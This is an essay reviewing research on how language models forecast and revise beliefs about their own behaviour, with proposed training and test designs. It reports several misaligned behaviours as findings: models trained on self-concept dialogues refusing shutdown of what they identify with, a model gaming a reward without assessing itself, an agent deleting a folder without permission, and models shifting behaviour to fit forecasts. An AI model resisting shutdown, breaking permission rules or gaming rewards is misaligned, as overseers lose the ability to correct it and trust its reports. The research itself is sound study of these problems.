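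When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed itself straying, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also increased attempts without improving their success rate. Telling an AI to watch for its own errors is therefore an easy way to get more corrections, but someone still has to check whether they are right.

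These experiments also show that a model can correct an output without identifying what caused the error. Llama returned to the topic of probability while the interference was still pushing it towards body positions. The corrected answer meets the user's immediate need, but the next one is likely to go wrong too if the cause persists.

### A broken rule

Suppose an agent tells a user that it asks before deleting files, then deletes a folder without asking, though nothing in the prompt gave it permission. The agent should first stop and tell the user what it did. If a backup exists, it should offer to restore the folder and wait for an answer, because restoring it without asking would break the same rule.

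The agent then updates its recorded estimate of how likely it is to act this way. Suppose it had put its chance of deleting without asking at 1%, but this was little more than a guess, so it gave the estimate only as much weight as 10 earlier cases. The new failure raises the estimate to 10%. A developer who knows this can make the software require confirmation before every deletion.

The agent should leave the rule alone. The user's reasons for wanting to be asked don't depend on how often the agent asks, so a failure to ask doesn't weaken them. If the rule turned out to be a bad one, for instance because the user was tired of approving temporary files, that would be a reason for the user, not the agent, to change it.

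But keeping the value and calling the violation a mistake can be self-flattery. A person who lies every week and says each time "that wasn't the real me" is using the value of honesty to avoid admitting that they lie regularly. Models may be inclined to do the same, since they estimate lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The worry is justified when someone treats "I value asking first" as both a standard and a description. No number of failures refutes the standard "I should ask first", but each failure is evidence against "I value asking first", because that claim also describes what guides the agent's behaviour. With the figures from the earlier calculation, a single failure would leave about even odds that the agent only talks about asking permission.

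An observer can tell whether an agent is being honest or flattering itself by looking at its forecast of its own behaviour. An agent that writes "I should ask first, and I failed to in 4 of the last 20 cases" has kept its value without making its self-model less accurate. If it makes the same apology after every failure and still puts its failure rate at 1%, it is using the value to protect its self-model from evidence. Treating a value as highly entrenched is therefore risky, because the agent may also protect factual beliefs that only sound like values.

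### How one act can change a self-description

The opposite mistake is for an AI to redefine itself because of a single failure. Two classic psychological theories disagree about why people's actions change what they believe about themselves. In an experiment Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith published in 1959, participants did an extremely dull task and then accepted either $1 or $20 to tell the next person it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did.

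Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance. A dollar is too little to justify a lie, so the participants felt uncomfortable about the conflict between what they thought and what they had said, and they relieved the discomfort by changing what they thought. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is that people often work out their attitudes as an outsider would, from their behaviour and its circumstances, which can explain the change without any discomfort. An outsider would infer that someone who praised a task for $1 probably liked it, but could not infer this about someone paid $20, because the money is enough to explain the praise.

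In Anscombe's terms, Bem's participants act like the detective, while Festinger's act like a shopper who changes the list to match the basket. Bem's account, including its allowance for circumstances, is close to how a model should apply Bayes' rule to its own tendencies. If a developer typed B into the model's turn, the developer's action explains B as fully as the $20 explained the praise, and the model can infer nothing about itself from B. Dissonance is the more worrying process for an agent that has broken a rule, because the easiest way to remove the conflict may be to decide that the rule never mattered much.

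Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, turned both theories into programs, using the language model Gemma 2 to play the participants. They also included Elliot Aronson's theory, in which a conflict matters only if it threatens someone's view of themselves as moral or competent. The Festinger and Aronson programs list the participant's current attitudes and beliefs and look for a conflict. If they find an important one, they record that the participant is uncomfortable, propose three ways to resolve the conflict, choose one and store it in memory. The Bem program does not look for conflict, and has the participant answer three questions about its own behaviour.

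All three programs reproduced the dull-task result and two others. In one, people rate items and then choose between them. In the other, people who expect to have to eat a worm often choose to eat it even after they get an alternative. A plain version of Gemma 2 with no theory built in showed no change of attitude in any of the experiments. Because all three theories succeeded, the simulation gives no reason to prefer one. The simulation also needed a good deal of adjustment by hand. In early versions, every character waited in the same café before the experiment, and the café made some of them uncomfortable because it didn't suit their personalities.

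The programs are more useful as worked-out versions of the theories than as evidence about how models behave by default. (GPT-4o shifted its attitudes after writing an essay, without any such program.) In the dissonance programs, a conflict can end with a changed belief, a changed attitude or a plan to behave differently. The character chooses based on how easy each option is, its personality and its past habits. None of these factors depends on which side of the conflict was mistaken. An agent built this way could give up a good rule because a new rule was easier to adopt than a new habit.

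Matyas and colleagues also tested self-affirmation. In these experiments, people who first affirm a value important to them change their attitudes less, or not at all, and the programs did the same. This suggests that an agent could handle a lapse by restating the rule before it examines the failure, so that admitting the failure doesn't seem to require giving up the rule. Nobody appears to have tried this with an agent that had actually broken a rule.

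After people give up drinking, a single drink is more likely to lead to more drinking if they see it as proof that they lack self-control than if they blame the situation. Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon, who studied relapse, called this the abstinence violation effect.

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides direct evidence that descriptions can change what language models choose. Hao and Ho trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights. Others learned that they were the running process, the whole family of related models, their goal, or their preferences. Each version saw 1,200 dialogues, from which the researchers had removed every preference, intention and value judgement. The dialogues stated what would end the self but never that ending it would be bad.

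The models then read scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of these five things permanently. Each version became more likely to refuse a proposal to end what it had learned to identify with. The increase averaged 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Refusals fell in 14 of the 20 combinations where the proposal concerned something else, so the models had not become more protective in general. The version that identified with its weights agreed to a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model.

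These choices were hypothetical, and a thousand training dialogues are a much stronger influence than one log entry. The descriptions also concerned what the model is, not how it behaves. Still, a single inserted sentence about confidence changes how often models use a tool, and the two findings together are a reason to word entries carefully. If an agent reads "I am an agent that ignores permissions" before every task, that description may make it more likely to ignore them, whereas "On Tuesday I deleted a folder without asking" only records an event. An agent should therefore record failures as dated events with counts, and write a general description only when the counts support one.

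That advice carries a risk. If general descriptions steer behaviour, flattering ones do too, so a developer might be tempted to give an agent a false record of perfect obedience, hoping the agent will live up to it. The agent would then have no reason to check its work, and its forecasts would mislead the people who rely on them. It is safer to put the encouragement in the rule and keep the record accurate.

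### Whether the model chose its output

All this assumes that a model can break a commitment. One objection is that it cannot, because responsibility requires an agent that has commitments and takes its actions to be its own. On this view, a learned mapping from inputs to probabilities, followed by a random draw, fully describes a model's output. Any meaning in the text comes from the people who wrote the training data and the people who read the output. The random draw makes the output vary, but this is no more a choice than a roll of dice is, and a passage of moral reasoning is just more output. B may then violate a standard, but the model did not choose B and is not responsible for it.

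Much of this can be true without affecting what should happen after B. If a factory saw cuts boards to 1.9 metres when the order was for 2, the saw needs correcting rather than the order, even though nobody blames the saw. Anscombe's distinction requires only a standard and a performance. The argument also applies more to the draw than to the probabilities. The model didn't pick the random number that produced B, but the 2% came from its training and context, and an instruction or a good argument in the prompt may reduce it to 0.1%. A tendency that can be changed by giving reasons is worth correcting. A critic can answer that responding to the words of a reason isn't the same as being guided by it, and the example of the agent and the folder doesn't rule that out.

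The disagreement matters most for what the agent should say. If the argument is right, "I'm ashamed of what I did" is false. The agent can accurately say "I deleted the folder without your permission, and I can restore it," which also tells the user what they need to know.

### What developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document describing how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes, take ownership of them and learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. Anthropic also acknowledges that training is imperfect, so Claude may find traits in itself that don't fit the document, and hopes Claude can recognise such flaws and keep its deeper commitments. An AI following this approach would update its beliefs about its own behaviour without changing its standards.

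OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version lists "failures originating with GPT" as one of three sources of risk. It requires the model to support correction and to flag any evidence that it is misaligned. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the change, adds that the model should make its errors and risks visible. The model must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. So an agent that deleted a folder can't excuse itself by saying the folder was probably fake.

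The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separated misaligned goals from execution errors, in which the model understands the task but carries it out badly. Mowshowitz regrets that the new version combines them. The distinction is useful after a failed self-prediction because an execution error requires a better check, while a misaligned goal means the agent's account of its own values is wrong and its developers need to know.

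The 2025 version also gives the assistant's own earlier messages no authority and bars them from affecting how it reads higher-level principles. An agent that broke a rule in one message therefore can't treat that message as a precedent in the next. Mowshowitz describes this order of authority as fundamentally unchanged in the new version. KIberblick reports that the new version has a similar rule about users, under which the model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. The same caution would suit a model's conclusions about itself.

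Both companies' documents are like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, because they set out what the models should do. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and where they differ, it intends to change the models. But a model trained on such a document may repeat it when asked how it behaves, as if the list were the detective's record of what it does. That might be one reason models underestimate how often they do harmful things. A user who asks "Do you delete files without permission?" needs to know what the model actually does. If the model has only the rule to go on, it should answer that it is supposed to ask first but can't say how often it fails to.

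## Training a model to revise its self-model well

After an agent counts how often it deletes files without asking, the figure can be stored in the conversation, in a memory file or in the model's weights. A revision in the conversation lasts until the conversation ends or the software cuts old text to make room, and both the user and the model can add to it or contradict it. A revision in a memory file lasts until someone edits it. The agent can often write to the file, but the developer or user decides whether the software loads it next time. A revision in the weights affects every user and lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Only the developer can change the weights, so a surprising output affects them only if the developer later trains on a record of it.

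An agent can learn a lot by revising a memory file, without any training. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns unfamiliar video games while its language model's weights stay fixed. The agent keeps a rulebook in plain English, turns it into a program and uses the program to predict the result of each move. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the rulebook. For example, it replaces the rule that a badge flips like a mirror image with the rule that the badge rotates clockwise. It accepts the new program only if the program reproduces every observation so far and the language model judges that it follows the rulebook. The agent cleared all 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning rules by playing, with 44% of the moves people needed.

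That rulebook describes the games, not the agent, but a self-model file could work similarly. The check would have to be looser, because one B doesn't refute "A 98% of the time", whereas one wrong prediction refutes a rule of a deterministic game. The agent would also face a problem that Zhao and colleagues describe. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" fit the record equally well. Likewise, an agent that failed to output JSON on three long prompts can't tell whether the length or the format was the cause until it tries a short prompt.

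A file can preserve a good revision, but the model still has to make it. Most research on improving this ability changes the weights.

### Rewarding accurate reports about prompt edits

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on questions about their own behaviour. They started with questions from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four used in their benchmark. For each question, a helper model proposed an edit meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it the same. The target model answered both versions several times. If the edit worked as intended, the researchers labelled the pair "changed" or "unchanged" to match the observed result. If it didn't, the helper revised the edit, and the researchers dropped the question if no revision worked. They built a separate dataset for each target model, because an edit that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

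The target model then had to say whether each edit would change its answer. It earned 0.5 points for a reply in the right format and up to 1 more for accuracy. These points were the rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn high rewards. The researchers used the same records to create the other kinds of question in their benchmark, including forecasts of rates, and trained three models on a mixture of all the question types.

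| Model | Average skill before | Average skill after | Share of the raw-score gain due to better self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

The rest of the raw-score gain came from formatting. Before training, models sometimes used their whole word budget on reasoning and scored zero because they never gave an answer. Even after training, Llama did no better than a constant answer on five of the nine tasks. In the task closest to "A 98% of the time", the model predicts how often a feature will appear in its output. On that task, Llama's skill rose from −0.116 to −0.006 and GPT-OSS's from −0.103 to −0.037, so neither beat the dummy predictor. Qwen's rose only from 0.050 to 0.056.

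A model can also earn the reward without considering its own behaviour. Late in training, one model was asked how confident it would be in its answer to a question. It replied that it was 95% confident it could "correctly explain the requested format", and received the full reward.

Training on one kind of question often improved performance on the others, but unevenly. For Qwen and GPT-OSS, training on the best single task worked slightly better than training on the whole mixture. The researchers also tried a harder set of long conversations about behaviours such as self-preservation. In these, the model had to predict how a judge would score its conduct after an earlier message was edited. Training only on these conversations improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the original benchmark but made Qwen worse.

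The training method made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama only to predict how likely an edit was to change its answer, reinforcement learning raised its average skill across the benchmark from −0.007 to 0.070, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to −0.069. The drop occurred because the fine-tuned model often wrote gibberish when a question needed a different format. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't repair the damage in Llama, though it repaired most of it in Qwen.

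Better self-reports didn't consistently depend on a model's access to itself. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. Qwen had a skill of 0.129 at predicting itself, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS had a skill of 0.125 at predicting itself, compared with 0.085 for Qwen predicting GPT-OSS. Llama started out much weaker than Qwen, so the gap in general ability may have hidden any advantage Llama had from access to itself.

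### The moving target

Training a model to predict itself adjusts the same weights that produce its behaviour, so the training may change that behaviour and leave the model with an accurate description of how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by fine-tuning four models on records of each model's own tendency to agree. The researchers then measured each model's forecasts and behaviour again, on 40 categories of question left out of the training. The table shows how well forecasts correlated with behaviour.

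| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Size of the change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Qwen shows the problem most clearly, since its new forecasts fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed the most. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes itself as it was before training, but in their figures its forecasts fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. Training may have moved Llama's behaviour closer to its forecasts, though the experiment doesn't test this.

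One remedy is to measure the new behaviour, train the original model $M_0$ on that record instead, and repeat:

$$M_{k+1}=\text{finetune}(M_0,\ \text{behaviour}(M_k))$$

The process reaches a fixed point when $M_{k+1}$ behaves like $M_k$, because $M_{k+1}$ then behaves as its training data describe. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round, which brought Gemma close to a fixed point.

Zeng and colleagues tested a similar remedy by periodically measuring the model again during training and replacing out-of-date labels. They report no significant benefit, and suggest that their training changed behaviour too little for new labels to matter. That explanation fits their results for supervised fine-tuning. They measured how often a model ranked an edit that changed its answer above one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing. With their best format for the training examples, the score was 0.731 without new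 labels and between 0.718 and 0.725 with them. But in reinforcement learning, the score was 0.700 without new labels and between 0.506 and 0.665 with them, depending on the relabelling schedule. If behaviour had hardly changed, accurate new labels should have made hardly any difference, so the relabelling itself may have introduced errors.

The two studies used different models, questions and training methods, so neither shows how much behaviour will change in another case. A developer can find out by measuring the behaviour again after training, even if the training used fixed labels.

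Fine-tuning can also make a model look more self-aware by making it behave more like other models. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-descriptions and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But a forecast based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them, which leaves a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma. The other three models had specific gains of 0.07 to 0.14 on this test, but none of the four gained consistently across the other tests.

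Learning to predict single answers also did not teach models about their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with about 30,000 questions. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its own replies rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour only went from 0.18 to 0.19. This fits their earlier point that a single run of the model contains its next answer but not how often it behaves a certain way across many situations.

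### Training a model to report what changed its answer

When a model predicts that it will choose A but then chooses B, it needs to determine whether something in the prompt caused it to choose B. If it chose B only because the user suggested B, its prediction may still be right for the same prompt without the suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make this distinction with a method called CREDIT.

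The model answers a question that comes with a suggested answer, then ends with a line stating what information it relied on, or "none". The researchers remove the suggestion and run the question four more times. If the suggested answer appears at most once, they conclude that the model's original answer depended on the suggestion. If it appears three or four times, the model would probably have given it anyway. They discard cases where it appears twice. They then correct only the last line of each reply to match the result and fine-tune the model on the corrected replies.

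Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on answers that depended on the suggestion and its accuracy on answers that didn't, so guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored at most 0.66 without this training. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters started between 0.49 and 0.80 and reached 0.85 to 0.90 after it. Agreement with the user couldn't explain the whole improvement, because Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77 among answers that matched the suggestion.

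Supervised fine-tuning worked here, although it failed to transfer in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. The results may differ because the training replies here were the model's own apart from one line, and because the tests asked for that same line.

When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the answer the user sees. Training on user suggestions alone also made the model worse at crediting other sources. Its score for crediting the output of software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nobody. Training on four kinds of information prevented this drop and helped with some kinds it had not been trained on, but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

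### Training the revision itself

CREDIT teaches a model to explain an answer, but not to change a belief. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to change beliefs in a set of puzzles called BeliefTrack. In one puzzle, a hidden rule accepts or rejects groups of three numbers, and the model must list every candidate rule that fits the evidence so far. The list should stay the same when new evidence adds nothing. If the puzzle corrects an earlier piece of evidence, the model may have to restore a rule it had eliminated. A second puzzle asks which faults could explain the readings from an electrical circuit.

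The reward is the number of rules that appear in both the model's list $S$ and the correct list $S^*$, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$R=\frac{|S\cap S^*|}{|S\cup S^*|}$$

If two rules fit and the model names just one, it earns only 0.5, even if that rule turns out to be right.

Qwen3.5-9B learned this well. A puzzle counted as a failure if the model got it wrong in any of three attempts. Training on the number puzzles cut failures to keep a correct list from 47% to 6%, and failures to update it from 60% to 8%. On the circuit puzzles, which this version was not trained on, failures to keep a correct list fell from 43% to 20%, and failures to update it from 63% to 21%. The model also became much better at ignoring irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority, although its training contained none. Telling the untrained model to track the evidence carefully raised its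 failures to update on the number puzzles from 60% to 69%.

This is the best evidence here that training can improve revision in general, but the puzzles are much simpler than a self-model. Each puzzle comes with a complete list of possible explanations, and each piece of evidence either rules one out or doesn't. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant remarks might start ignoring legitimate feedback.

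The drift that Kim and colleagues found when a model answers one question repeatedly calls for a different kind of training. They added a self-consistency loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\left[H\!\left(\hat p^{(k_2)},\,\hat p^{(k_1)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the model's average probability for each option at the $k$-th answer from now, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed target is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Training treats the later probabilities as fixed and moves the earlier ones towards them, so the model learns to start with the probabilities it would otherwise have reached later. This greatly reduced the drift. With one to five sample answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed at 77–78%, compared with 78% when asked once.

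Stable beliefs can still be wrong. On one set of science questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 0.125 when the model was asked once. After the training, the gap was 0.085 with five sample answers in the prompt but 0.194 with one. The loss also can't teach a model to learn from evidence, because a model that never changes its forecast has no drift to penalize. The loss could stop a model from changing its self-model merely because it has repeated itself, but training would need something else to reward the changes that evidence justifies.

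### A proposed training episode

These methods suggest a way to train the whole sequence from forecast to revision. No published study appears to have tested the proposal below.

1. The model reads a prompt and forecasts how often it will choose A.
2. Software runs the prompt without the forecast and shows the model the output, the temperature and a log of who wrote each part. In some episodes, the software inserts B itself or adds a user's suggestion.
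3. The model names the likely cause and gives a revised forecast for new runs of the original prompt.
4. Software runs the original prompt 20 more times on the current version of the model and scores both forecasts.

The score is the squared difference between a forecast and the rate in the new runs. As with the Brier score, a forecast equal to the true rate does best on average. Using 20 runs instead of one cuts the error due to chance to a twentieth, or about 0.001 for a true rate of 98%.

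Each forecast should be scored separately, with no reward for improvement from the first to the second. If improvement were rewarded, a model with a true rate of 98% could forecast 50%, then 98%, and gain 0.23 points for correcting an error it had made on purpose.

The mix of prompts also matters, because the model learns from it how often to expect its self-model to be wrong. In the earlier example, B had a 2% chance if the self-model was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong, so a single B raised the probability of error from 5% to 51%. If a developer fills half the training set with prompts where the self-model is wrong, the model will learn to raise that probability to 95% after a single B, and will overreact in ordinary use.

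### How the training could go wrong

The model might learn to apologise instead of revising. It could write "I was wrong about myself and have updated my view" after every B and keep forecasting 98%. Qwen made acknowledgements in its reasoning that didn't appear in its answers, which shows that training can improve one part of a reply and leave another unchanged. The safest reward is based on the new forecast, regardless of how the apology is worded. Training should also include some episodes that call for almost no revision, such as ones where the log shows that a developer inserted B.

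Blaming chance every time is a subtler failure, because it barely worsens the model's score. With the figures above, B appears in only 3.9% of episodes. After a B, forecasting 79% instead of staying at 98% reduces the average squared error by about 0.038. Averaged over all episodes, the reduction is only 0.0015, so the training would barely discourage a model that never revised. To strengthen the signal, developers could keep every episode that ended in B and discard most of the others. This wouldn't distort what the model learns to forecast after a B, because it can see the outcome and the proportion of wrong self-models among the Bs stays the same. But it would distort the first forecasts, which should be scored on the full set. The examples also need to include every cause. A model that sees only chance outputs and insertions may never learn to report that its self-model was wrong, much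 as the model trained on user suggestions stopped crediting tools.

The most serious risk is that the model changes its behaviour to fit the forecast. If a model chooses A 60% of the time, its rate is hard to guess. If it starts choosing A every time, "100%" becomes a perfect forecast, and the reward rises without any gain in self-knowledge. Hiding the forecast during the new runs prevents the model from reading and following it, but training could still change the weights in a way that shifts the behaviour. Developers would have to compare the rates before and after training and check whether any change was one they wanted.

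Training a model to act on its beliefs makes sense when those beliefs are about the world. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes agents that had to write down which answers were still possible. In one set of tasks, most of their premature answers came while their notes still listed several possibilities, so following the notes would have helped. But when the notes wrongly named a single answer, the agents without the paper's training gave a final answer on 72% to 99% of those turns. The result of acting on a mistaken belief about the world can expose the mistake, whereas an agent that acts on a mistaken belief about itself can make that belief true. An agent that predicts "I will delete the folder without asking" should stop and ask, even though that makes the prediction wrong.

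Good results on the training prompts might not carry over to ordinary use either. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report that training older Claude models on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved their results on that test but not in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced their own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although those dilemmas were very different from the test cases. Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

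One could test a similar indirect approach for self-models by training a model to help people or other agents work out why their forecasts failed. The model might learn to ask for a log, count the successes and rerun the prompt before deciding what to believe. It is unclear whether it would do the same after its own unexpected B.

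## Checking that a model revises its self-model well

A model may explain convincingly why it output B and still forecast its next outputs badly, so a test has to compare its forecasts with what it does afterwards. Recent studies have done part of this by comparing models' self-reports with their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that human and AI raters largely agreed on which models were more cautious, but the models' ratings of their own caution correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for some traits, higher self-ratings generally went with behaviour that showed less of the trait.

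More specific questions predict behaviour better, but partly because asking them can change the behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a task, then gave them the task. When both happened in one conversation, answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to other people's opinions), about as high as in people. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy they have just been asked to evaluate. A test that asks for the forecast and measures the behaviour in the same conversation may therefore reward a model for following its forecast rather than for knowing itself.

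### A proposed test

No published study appears to have run the test below, which is a proposal assembled from published methods.

1. In a fresh conversation, show the model a prompt and a log of earlier runs. Ask how often new runs will end in B, and ask for several unrelated self-forecasts, such as how often it replies in the user's language.
2. Run the prompt 200 times at a known temperature, with the forecast hidden. Save all the Bs and some of the As.
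3. In a new conversation, show the model the log, its forecast and one or more saved outputs, and explain how the testers picked them. Ask for a new forecast, the likely cause of any B, and the unrelated forecasts again.
4. Run the prompt another 200 times and score both forecasts against these new runs.

With the log, testers can calculate what the new forecast should be, because the log records how much evidence the old one was based on. Without a log, they can infer how much weight the model gives its forecast. If one B moves the forecast from 2% to 10%, the model is treating the original 2% as if it were based on about 11 runs. Testers can then check whether its later revisions imply the same weight.

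The wording of the question also affects the forecast. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, 72% of models' forecasts about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. The zeros were often statements of policy, such as "I would not", although the question asked for a number out of 100. If a model forecasts 0% despite a B in its log, testers should ask again about "a system with this log" before concluding that the model can't read the evidence.

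### A worked case

Suppose an agent can either ask before deleting a folder or delete it without asking. The log contains 50 runs, and the agent deleted the folder without asking in one of them, so it forecasts a 2% rate of doing so. The testers then show it the first ten new runs, including two in which it didn't ask, and it raises its forecast to 15%. In the last step, it deletes the folder without asking in 12 of 200 runs, or 6%.

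The agent should have forecast (1 + 2) / (50 + 10), or 5%, according to the formula for updating a rate. The table compares the three forecasts with the new runs.

| Forecast for B | Squared difference from 6% | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before the revision | 0.0016 | 0.0580 |
| 5%, the Bayesian revision | 0.0001 | 0.0565 |
| 15%, the agent's revision | 0.0081 | 0.0645 |

The agent was right to raise its forecast, but it went so far that it would have scored better by not revising at all.

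Testers need to measure the size of the revision separately, because an overreaction can score well by luck. If the new runs had contained 14% Bs, the agent's forecast of 15% would have scored better than the Bayesian 5%. Here the forecast rose by 13 points when the evidence justified 3, so the revision was about four times as large as it should have been. Over many trials, testers can plot the actual changes against the Bayesian ones and fit a line, whose slope is 1 if the revisions are the right size on average. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used this slope to study Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games. For beliefs read from the model's internal activity, the slope was about 1 in early rounds but less than 1 in later ones, when the model revised too little. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) makes a similar comparison with exact Bayesian answers, taking models' beliefs either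 from the numbers they state or from their token probabilities.

Testers should also check that beliefs unrelated to the failure stay the same. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes a code-editing agent built to write a prediction before each edit, grade it against the raw results, and then revise its beliefs one at a time, leaving alone any that the results don't address. Suppose the folder-deleting agent also lowers its forecast for replying in the user's language from 99% to 90%. To tell whether that drop is meaningful, testers need to know how much the forecast varies when they simply ask the same question twice.

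*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a baseline of this kind in a game that tests whether models can anticipate their own answers. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told that the answer was wrong and has to choose a different one, which it can do reliably only if it can predict what it would have said. Models also change some answers just because the prompt is worded differently, so in a comparison condition they are told that their response "was lost" and answer again. The equivalent in the proposed test is to ask for all the forecasts again without showing any output. If the forecast about language moves by one point in that condition, a drop of nine points is a real side effect of the revision.

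The same baseline helps check that the agent keeps its forecast when nothing has contradicted it. A single A should barely change the forecast, so any visible change after an A is either noise or a mistake.

Finally, the order in which the agent sees the runs shouldn't affect its final forecast. If it sees the two Bs first, its forecast should rise to 5.8% and then fall to 5% over the eight As. If it sees the As first, its forecast should fall to 1.7% and then rise to 5%. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model estimating an unknown function could reach different conclusions when it saw the same observations in a different order, whereas a standard statistical method always reached the same one. Order can legitimately matter if the developer updated the agent partway through, so all the runs should come from one version.

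### A check that needs no Bayesian answer

When testers can't calculate the right revision, they can still check whether revisions are predictable. Under the martingale condition described earlier, the current forecast should not reveal which way the next one will move. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by fitting

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the belief before the evidence, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the line doesn't explain. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reads a positive $\beta_1$ as entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. It reads a negative $\beta_1$ as overreaction.

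That paper also warns that noise in the measured beliefs biases the result. A forecast that is too high by chance will tend to be lower next time, which looks like overreaction. If a fifth of the variation in stated forecasts is noise of this kind, a perfectly rational model will have a $\beta_1$ of −0.2. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces this bias.

The proposed test creates another bias because it saves all the Bs but only some of the As. If half the outputs shown are Bs, forecasts of a 2% rate will rise on average even if every revision is correct. Testers have to weight the trials so that As and Bs count in their natural proportions before calculating $\beta_1$.

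### How many runs the test needs

The standard error of a measured rate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a true rate $p$ and $n$ runs. With a true rate of 2% and 200 runs, it is about one percentage point. A typical result is therefore between two and six Bs, which is enough to rule out a rate of 20% but not one of 4%.

The usual practice of adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly for rare outputs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars in tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. If 20 runs contain no Bs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were certainly 0%, but even a true rate of 13% would produce no Bs in 20 runs about 6% of the time. Exact calculations avoid this problem. For four Bs in 200 runs, they give a 95% range of about 0.5% to 5%.

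To decide how many runs they need, testers should first choose the smallest difference they care about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of planning, known as power analysis, to check whether an evaluation can answer its question at all. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, covers the case of testing one rate against a fixed value. Suppose the forecast is $p_0$ and the testers want to notice if the true rate is $p_1$. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they need about

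$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

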